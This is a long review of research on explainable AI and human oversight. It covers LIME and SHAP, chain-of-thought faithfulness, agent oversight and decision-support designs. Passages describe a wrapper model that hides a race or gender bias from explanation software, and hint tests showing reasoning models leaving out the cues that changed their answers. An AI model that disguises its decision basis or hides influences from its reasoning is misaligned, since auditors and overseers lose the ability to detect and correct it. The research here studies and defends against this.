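The planted tags imitate an accidental flaw, but a dishonest developer could also hide a flaw on purpose. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP send to a model are often unlike any real case. If the software changes each feature separately, it may produce a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job.

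Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a second model to recognise such copies. They then combined it with a biased model *f* and a harmless model ψ:

**e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise**

Slack and colleagues tested a model that gives real applicants biased decisions but mostly gives explanation software harmless ones. They used data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased decisions were based only on race or, for the loans, only on gender. The researchers report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any of the test cases.

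The trick works against methods that test a model with artificial inputs. It takes deliberate effort, so it does not show that an honest bank's explanations are false. But even without the trick, a model may behave strangely on cases unlike its training data, and this can distort LIME and SHAP explanations.

An auditor could have caught these particular models without explanations. The models divided people entirely by race or gender, and anyone comparing their decisions on real people would have seen this. A subtler bias would be harder to find with either method.

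Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). Rawal and colleagues developed AXE, a test that uses only real cases. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds the past cases most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model gave them the same decision. If a model decides by race, people of the same race will have received the same decision, but people who match on a decoy feature often will not. The researchers report that AXE detected the deception every time.

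This result comes from AXE's own developers, who tested it against a known attack. AXE may also have a weakness, because a feature can predict a model's decisions even if the model doesn't use it. For example, if a bank's model uses race but not postcode, and people of different races live in different districts, an explanation based on postcode could still score well.

No test is likely to catch every deception. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a proof that a developer can disguise an unfair model from an auditor who relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model, even when the model's predictions are public. It also describes a result showing that detecting such disguises can require an impractical amount of computation.

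### Four explanations of one prediction

Explanations can conflict even when nobody is trying to deceive. Rawal and colleagues took a neural network that predicted diabetes and used four methods to explain its prediction for a single patient:

| Method | Evidence for diabetes | Evidence against diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Family history score (most important) | None singled out |
| SHAP | Glucose (most important) | Body mass index |
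| LIME | Glucose, body mass index | Insulin |
| Integrated gradients | Glucose, body mass index | Blood pressure |

A doctor who saw the SHAP explanation would think the patient's weight had counted against diabetes. The same doctor would think the opposite after seeing the LIME explanation.

The usual defence of explanation methods that disagree is that they measure different things. A gradient describes how a tiny change in an input would affect the prediction, while SHAP compares the patient with a set of reference patients. If the patient weighs less than most of the reference group, SHAP may give body mass index a negative contribution, even though the predicted risk would rise if the patient gained weight. Both explanations could then be faithful to the model. But the doctor usually sees only one of them, and may not know what it measures.

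A company with several answers to choose from can also mislead people without saying anything false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that it can pick the most flattering valid counterfactual. For example, a bank whose model would have approved an applicant with either a higher income or a different race could mention only the income, and its explanation would still pass any test of whether it was true.

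### What no method of a certain kind can do

Some of these problems would remain even if nobody cheated and the software worked perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that meet two conditions. The features' shares must add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. If one model is the sum of two others, each feature's share must also be the sum of its shares in those two. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

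The proof also assumes that the model could take many different shapes, as neural networks can. Under these assumptions, someone who uses the shares to judge, for example, whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output may do no better than by guessing at random.

For example, suppose a model's only feature is income, and it gives a risk of 0.20 at the average income and 0.30 at an applicant's income. The shares must add up to the difference, so income gets a share of 0.10. That share depends only on the two risks, so an officer who reads "income: 0.10" cannot tell whether an extra £1,000 would lower the applicant's risk, leave it unchanged, or raise it slightly before it began to fall.

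The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often. If the risk falls steadily as income rises, the share points in the right direction. The proof doesn't cover LIME, which does not generally meet the first condition, but that is no evidence that LIME does better. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. To find out what an extra £1,000 would do, the officer can add it to the application and run the model again.

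### What a wrong explanation does to people

Most experiments on over-reliance test wrong advice from the AI, but an explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 136 people who identified bird species with an AI's help. It also considered how much the participants knew about birds and how assertively the explanations were worded. Incorrect explanations and participants' expertise both affected how people relied on the AI and how well the human-AI team performed.

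The harm can also last after people stop using the AI. In *Don't be Fooled*, first released in 2024, Spitzer and colleagues gave some of their 160 participants correct advice with incorrect explanations. These human-AI teams did worse, and the participants then did worse at the task alone because they had picked up faulty reasoning.

Inaccurate explanations can mislead newcomers, who may treat them as training. Suppose a model correctly refuses a series of risky loans, but the explanations wrongly list the applicants' short time with their employers as the reason. A new loan officer who sees that the model is usually right may start refusing everyone who has just changed jobs. The bank's accuracy figures for the model would not reveal this problem.

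These experiments used explanations that were wrong about the task, so a participant who knew enough about birds could notice the mistake. That knowledge wouldn't help with an explanation that is sensible but untrue of the model, such as a heatmap that covers the bird when the network relied on the branch behind it. The experiments therefore don't show how people would cope with the kind of unfaithful explanation that the randomisation tests exposed.

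### Using a model that people can read

One way to avoid unfaithful explanations is to use a model that people can interpret directly. Rudin (2019) argues for such models partly on the grounds that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the original model in every case, it would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original. If a bank has 1,000 applicants and its explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, 100 of them will be misleading, and neither the officers nor the applicants will know which ones.

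With a scorecard, the explanation is the calculation that produced the decision, so the two cannot differ. The trick that fooled LIME and SHAP would also be much harder to hide, because anyone reading the rules could see that the model treated unusual cases differently.

The main objection to interpretable models is that they may be less accurate. Rudin replies that many problems have a large Rashomon set, which is a group of different models that are about equally accurate. A large set probably contains at least one model simple enough to read, so a developer who has not searched for one cannot claim that accuracy requires an opaque model.

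Rudin's critics can answer that the search may fail, and that even a small loss of accuracy matters when there are many decisions. If a readable model is one percentage point less accurate, a bank that makes 100,000 loan decisions a year will get 1,000 more of them wrong. With data in tables, a bank can measure the loss by building both kinds of model and comparing them on the same applicants. Rudin accepts that the case for readable models is weaker with images.

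A readable model provides a faithful explanation, but it doesn't ensure that people catch the model's mistakes. The people who estimated apartment prices with a fully visible model still followed it when it gave an absurd price for an apartment with three bathrooms.

### Testing the model instead of explaining it

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. A heatmap does not show which features of the highlighted region influenced the network's output, and doctors will tend to assume they were the features a doctor would use. They recommend testing the model thoroughly instead, both on data from the hospital that developed it and on data from elsewhere. They think explanations can be useful for developing and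 auditing models, but warn against requiring them for every model used in clinics.

Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they are safe and effective.

Testing a model on data from other sources can expose the same flaws that explanations are supposed to reveal. The classifier that used the word "Posting" to identify atheists did far worse on web pages from elsewhere than on its own test posts, which showed that something was wrong before anyone had looked at an explanation. Likewise, a network that relies on one hospital's tag will probably do worse at a hospital that doesn't use it. The explanation is still useful afterwards because it can show the developer what to fix.

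However, the outside data must differ in the feature the network wrongly relies on. If two hospitals use the same tag, a network that relies on it could pass at both. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Testing it at another hospital might not have exposed this if the scanners there had been similar.

Validation also measures average performance. A doctor can learn from it that a model is right about 90% of patients, but not whether it is right about the next one. Separate results for different groups help, for example by showing a loan officer that the model does badly with self-employed applicants. The officer still cannot tell from those results which self-employed applicants the model has misjudged.

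Banks can test a model only on the applicants they accepted, because they rarely learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If a bank can read its model's rules, it can at least check whether those rules make sense for the applicants it rejected.

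## What changes when a language model explains itself in words?

A language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give reasons for its output in ordinary sentences. Suppose a bank uses one to read loan files and recommend decisions. If an officer asks why it recommended a refusal, it might answer that the applicant missed two payments this year and has a low income, which together suggest a high risk of default. The officer can read this without training, but newcomers often struggle with LIME explanations or unlabelled numbers.

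However, a written rationale is another output of the model, not a measurement of it. LIME and SHAP can mislead people, but they run the model on altered inputs and calculate an explanation from the results, so the explanation depends on how the model behaves. A language model produces its reasons the same way it produces everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word to continue the text so far. Nothing in this process compares the reasons with the calculations that led to the recommendation. (Stories that a language model writes from SHAP outputs are different, because they put another method's results into words.)

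### Reasons before and after the answer

A rationale can come after the answer or before it. Let *x* be the loan file and the officer's question, *y* the recommendation, *e* an explanation that follows the recommendation, and *c* reasoning that precedes it. The model then works in one of two orders:

**Answer first: x → y, then (x, y) → e**

**Reasoning first: x → c, then (x, c) → y**

If a language model gives its answer before its explanation, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. The model might make an equally convincing case for refusing or approving the applicant, depending on which it had already recommended.

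If the model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning becomes part of the text it uses to produce the answer and can influence it. Researchers call such reasoning a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones. But the model still works from the whole file, and something in the file can affect the recommendation without appearing in the reasoning.

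*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning, so the officer is reading generated text about other generated text.

### Testing written reasons with hints

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning leaves something out by adding a hint to the question. Suppose the bank's language model recommends approving a loan. A tester adds a note in which the branch manager says she would refuse it, and the model now recommends refusal. If the reasoning mentions only the missed payments, which were in the file both times, it has left out the note that changed the recommendation.

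*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes tests of this kind that Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. For example, they added to the prompt an answer that supposedly came from an expert. Such additions swayed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. The models predated today's reasoning models, so researchers later repeated the test.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Some hints were suggestions from the user, and others were answers that seemed to have leaked into the question's metadata. The test counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer. In simplified form, the measure is

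**faithfulness = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all answers that changed to match the hint**

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was also longer than faithful reasoning, so an officer should not assume that a long, detailed rationale is complete.

Young ran the test with 498 questions on 12 models that anyone can download. The scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The kind of hint also mattered. A user's suggestion, the hint most like the branch manager's note, was acknowledged in the reasoning 53.9% of the time across the 12 models.

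Young also searched for keywords that referred to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A person who reads only the final answer would therefore usually see no sign of the hint. The 87.5% figure probably overstates faithfulness, since a keyword search also counts passing mentions.

The scores are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It adds that the hint may appear only in a final check, without having affected the earlier steps.

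*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time to test whether the answer depends on it. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, less than 18% of the reasoning passed this test, and the paper calls the rest decorative. That label may be too harsh for easy questions, where a true and relevant sentence can still be unnecessary.

DeepSeek-R1 did well on this test, although it had acknowledged only 39% of the hints in Anthropic's study. The results are compatible because removing sentences shows whether the written reasoning affected the answer, while adding hints shows whether that reasoning left out something else that affected it. The bank's model could depend on every sentence it wrote about missed payments and still be influenced by the manager's note.

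Developers are unsure how faithful their models' reasoning is. Anthropic has said in reports on some of its more recent models that it has no reliable test of faithfulness, because those models no longer respond often enough to the hints used to test it. This seems to overstate the change, since newer Claude models still follow hints, although less often when the hint is wrong.

Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a model's stated reasoning may help people monitor it even if it does not fully reflect the model's calculations. If the rationale mentions the manager's note, the officer has learned something worth checking. If it doesn't, the note may still have influenced the model, just as Wachter's counterfactuals could leave out race even though the network used it.

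People are unlikely to notice what an explanation leaves out. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who saw one answer at a time trusted it as much when its explanation was unfaithful as when it was genuine.

### Explanations of visual puzzles

A rationale might improve a person's decision even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, because the argument can still be sound and a reader who can follow it may be able to check it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested written explanations on two types of problem. The participants were university students who earned money for each correct answer.

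The first two experiments used visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and participants had to work out the pattern and choose the missing panel from eight options.

In the first experiment, 27 master's students solved up to 16 puzzles. For each one, they answered, saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise their answer again. The explanation was either a written rationale from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from a network built for such puzzles. The screen showed that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

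| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they also saw its explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The explanation helped no more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, although with only 27 students the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

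Students' confidence in their own answers affected whether they followed the AI. When they disagreed with it, the least confident students switched to its answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident.

The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group had no AI, and one saw only the AI's answer. The other three saw the answer with one addition each: a written rationale, a heatmap, or the probability that the AI gave each option. Cohen and colleagues chose ten hard puzzles for each group with AI so that the AI was right on six.

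Students without AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference among them. The group with written rationales had the lowest error recovery, at 16.2%, and the group with probabilities had the highest, at 37.5%. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055). The two groups also saw answers from different AI systems, so the format of the support may not have caused the gap.

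Cohen and colleagues also calculated how often a simple rule based on the probabilities would have given the right answer. The rule was to accept the AI's answer if its first choice was more than ten percentage points ahead of its second, and otherwise to keep the student's. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, although nobody has tested it on a new group.

### Explanations of logic questions

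The third experiment gave 80 students ten logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). ChatGPT-5 supplied the AI's answers, and the researchers again chose questions so that it was right on six of the ten. Each group had 20 students:

| What students saw | Correct AI answers followed | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
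| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The group with ChatGPT-5's explanations was the only one to do better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. The formula for team accuracy shows how they did it:

**0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.535 + 0.190 = 0.725**

Students lost 6.5 points of accuracy by rejecting the AI's correct answers and gained 19 by correcting its wrong ones. They were 24 points more accurate than the group that saw only the AI's answer. About 16 of those points came from following more of the AI's correct answers, and 8 came from correcting more of its mistakes. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

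This is one of the best results for explanations in any experiment on human-AI teams, though it is small. No group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so we can't tell whether the students showed complementary performance. The paper also gives identical test statistics for error recovery and accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. Separate comparisons between the groups support the gain in accuracy, but the evidence for better error recovery is weaker.

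The explanations may have succeeded partly because they covered all four options. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each and showed students the text unedited. When the AI chose the wrong option, students could still read what it had written about the right one, which a rationale for the AI's choice alone would have left out.

Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons why written explanations helped with logic questions but not with puzzles. An LSAT question is already in words, so an explanation can point the reader to a step in the argument. But the reader has to turn a sentence about a visual pattern back into shapes and positions before using it.

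The AI systems also differed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes miscounted the shapes in a puzzle, and the researchers had to give it the correct numbers. ChatGPT-5 was a newer model working on text. Its probabilities were less useful because it often gave wrong answers a very high probability. The task, the AI and the style of explanation all changed between experiments, so the experiments can't show which mattered most.

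The LSAT result also does not seem to hold for every AI assistant. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Bo and colleagues gave people a language model's responses to LSAT logic questions. The researchers had set the model to be right half the time. People's accuracy improved by 10% but was still 4% lower than the model's.

### When the reader cannot check the argument

An LSAT passage contains everything a reader needs to find the answer, but in most bank decisions the file doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants also had to make predictions about students and incomes from information that didn't settle the answer. Written explanations increased their agreement with the AI but not their accuracy.

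More persuasive writing did not help. Participants took longest to decide when the explanations were extremely persuasive, even though the timer started only after the full text had appeared. The share of participants who were more accurate than the AI was 30% when they saw only the prediction, 31% with neutral explanations, 22.5% with persuasive ones and 24% with extremely persuasive ones, although these differences could be due to chance. Participants learned the correct answer after every case, so they had a better chance to adjust how much they relied on the AI than most loan officers have.

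A rationale can also lead people to overrate the model. Palod and colleagues report that Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations.

Palod and colleagues studied how explanations affect people who cannot check an answer. They gave 125 high-school graduates problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. They define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person accepts.

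| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Answer and a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations increase it. Showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged.

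Explanations that argued both for and against the answer produced the least false trust, so the researchers recommend them. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

The study shows more clearly how poorly people judge explanations. Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided cases but only 56.5% of the full reasoning. Yet DeepSeek-R1 had produced the full reasoning on the way to its answer, while a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided cases afterwards.

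Participants also seem to have taken helpful reasoning as a sign that the answer was correct. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, although only half of all the answers were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and their judgements were more accurate. Confused or clumsy reasoning may therefore be a useful warning, which a tidy summary could hide.

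### Agents that act in many steps

A loan officer who receives a recommendation has one answer to judge. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. For a loan application, it might collect the applicant's records, email their employer, calculate the risk and update the account. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such a system is much harder to oversee than one that gives a single prediction.

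Some of an agent's mistakes cause damage before there is a final result to review. An overseer can reject a bad recommendation, but may not be able to recover a file the agent has deleted or recall an email it has sent. The overseer therefore has to read the agent's plans, reasoning, commands and results as it works, and these appear faster than most people can take them in. Even simple things, such as why the agent chose a particular tool, may be impossible for the overseer to find out.

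*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that an agent can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so people also need to review how it got there. For example, an agent at the bank could make the correct loan decision after copying the applicant's data somewhere it should not be.

The person overseeing the agent is usually also its user. They want the task done, but the agent keeps stopping to ask for permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who get many such requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

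Close attention is hard to justify when errors are rare. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, independently of each other. An overseer who approves every step without looking will be right 99% of the time, but the agent will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). An overseer who spends 15 seconds on each step and notices half of the errors will need 50 minutes of reading on average to catch one (15 seconds / (0.01 × 0.5)).

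Agents usually provide a written record of their steps, and people find it hard to use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that works in a web browser. In the first, participants asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant who ordered food believed a record that listed three items added to the cart, when the browser showed only two.

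The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the record. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process, and displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse. A summary can make a plan look sensible while hiding a mistake in one of its steps.

Their final design listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few participants, but the pattern resembles that of Cohen's first experiment, in which explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy.

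*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how 36 people who knew some Python oversaw a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants had heard in advance that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, test it themselves and ask the agent about it.

People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide than confidence, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

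A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. When a hidden defect came right after a task whose checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group is small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records are necessary to solve these problems but doubt that they are enough. Explanations can be wrong, people seldom read them closely, and no display can make up for fatigue at the end of a long session. Reading explanations well also takes attention and knowledge of the task, which the paper argues people lose when they rely on automation for long periods.

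The paper reports no experiment, and some of its evidence for lost skills is people's descriptions of their own work. But Dissanayake's results support the view that knowledge of the task matters. Participants who rated themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden defects, compared with 16.7% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If programmers lose their skills because agents write most of their code, they will also become worse at checking it.

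## Which designs help an overseer more?

Most of the systems described so far give a person an answer along with reasons for accepting it. Designers can instead delay the answer, show only the evidence, send people only the cases where the AI's confidence is low, or pay people to work things out themselves. Some of these designs reduce over-reliance, but they can take more time, and people don't always like them.

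### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they accept AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient on 75% of the questions. On the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

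In the ordinary versions of the system, participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, along with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. The forcing versions offered the same suggestion and explanation, but participants had to do one of three things to see them:

- click a button to ask for them
- give their own answer, which they could then change
- wait 30 seconds, supposedly while the AI processed the image.

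The table shows how 199 people did at picking the ingredient to replace:

| Result | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did far worse than they would have done alone. Forcing also made no real difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing therefore seems to have made people slightly more likely to reject good advice too.

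The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both high and low scorers pick the right ingredient more often. But only the high scorers became significantly better at the whole task, including the choice of replacement. Their success rate on these questions rose from 2% to 11%. The low scorers' rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

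The high scorers gained the most but liked forcing less than the ordinary versions. With forcing, they trusted the AI less and rated their wish to use the system often at 3.44 out of 5, and 3.75 without it. The low scorers' ratings did not differ significantly between the two. The researchers worry that forcing could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't.

Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate this kind of friction better than users of consumer apps, who usually abandon demanding systems. Even professionals may not have the time, since a 30-second wait on each of 300 daily loan decisions would take a supervisor two and a half hours. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve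 the decision.

### Doctors and a failing AI

Giving their own answer before the AI's did not help doctors notice that the AI was failing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes all the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

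Participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but in the experiment its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. On the last ten, the pictures of the sound waves also came from different recordings than the sounds, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong. Half of them saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

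Average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had only 24 people, and the groups did not differ significantly over the whole experiment. This is weak evidence that answering first lowered accuracy, and there is no sign that it helped.

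The people who classified the sounds by themselves gave first answers that were about equally accurate throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. They lost accuracy when they revised their answers, and they also became less confident in their first answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the reported accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

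The results may differ because the overlooked ingredient was visible on the plate, whereas a heart murmur can be hard to identify with confidence even when forcing makes people look for evidence. People who are unsure of their first answer have little reason to keep it when a supposedly excellent system disagrees.

Other research suggests that the order does matter. In the third apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who set prices before they knew they would get help went on to correct the transparent model's errors as well as anyone else. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both clinicians and laypeople deferred to an AI more if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when they saw a language model's explanation first.

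Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering first could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills but also slow their diagnoses. A short experiment cannot measure whether doctors keep their skills.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that AI systems should often give no recommendation. He describes two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you the evidence for and against it. Miller calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI.

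Evaluative AI is based on abductive reasoning, in which a person notices something puzzling, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence about each, and settles on the one that fits best. Doctors do this with a patient's symptoms. If an AI recommends a diagnosis, the doctor must also work out why the AI chose it. An evaluative system would let the doctor name several possible conditions, and it would show which findings support or count against each one.

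A loan officer considering refusing an applicant would see the evidence for refusal (missed payments) and against it (nine years with the same employer). The officer could then ask for the evidence for and against offering a smaller loan. Contrastive explanations also discuss other options, but only to show why the AI's choice is better.

If the AI gives no verdict, the officer can't follow a wrong one. But the AI still selects which evidence to show, and what it leaves out could mislead the officer.

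Miller also objects to designs that try to suppress intuition. He cites a 2003 gastroenterology study in which diagnosing by intuition worked much better than going through hypotheses methodically. He thinks experts first use intuition to find a few likely answers and then test them, so a decision aid should help with the testing.

The approach is meant for fairly important decisions that come up rarely enough for people to explore the options. It would not suit a supervisor with hundreds of small loans to review. Miller says that over 100 people at one of his talks preferred Prudence and only three preferred Bluster, but they were judging descriptions and had not used either approach to make decisions.

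Miller's paper is a proposal and includes no experiment. Some experiments have tested parts of the idea, with mixed results. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against an AI's answer had the lowest rate of false trust, though the difference may be due to chance. In the pilot by Bansal and colleagues, highlighting evidence for both answers made people less accurate overall. Participants in both studies also saw the AI's answer, which an evaluative system would leave out.

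### Quotations without the AI's opinion

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, came closer to testing what happens when people see evidence without a verdict. The study concerned amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise other AI systems. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate.

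The researchers built an AI assistant that split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, wrote its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict as its confidence. Different groups of people then saw different parts of this output.

The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant judged 60.5% of them correctly, and people without help judged 69.3% correctly. Search results alone made no detectable difference to people's accuracy. Search results with selected quotations raised it to 73.3%, and no other version produced a significant improvement.

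The quotations helped when the assistant's hidden verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The figures for people without help imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, not the 69.3% reported, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

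People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Showing people two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", neither helped nor hurt.

Quotations may work better because they can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. If a sentence gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening, a reader who sees the right year in a quotation can correct it, even if the AI judged the sentence accurate. The AI's written reasoning, by contrast, tends to lead the reader to the AI's verdict.

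In a later round, many of the raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made raters less accurate than they were without help. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep adapting the assistance as people's skills change.

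### Showing the AI's confidence or acting on it

A confidence score is meant to show people where to be careful. If a bank's model is 95% sure of one decision and 55% sure of another, the officer should spend more time on the second. This works only if the scores roughly match how often the AI is right. In Cohen's experiment with logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to wrong answers.

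Showing the AI's confidence has rarely helped much. In the experiment with meals, adding it to an explanation made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong in the fact-checking study, people who saw its verdict and confidence did significantly worse than people without help, even though the confidence scores were fairly accurate and were low for the sentences it got wrong. People who saw only the verdict also did worse, but the difference fell just short of significance. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study suggesting that expressing uncertainty in words may work better than using numbers.

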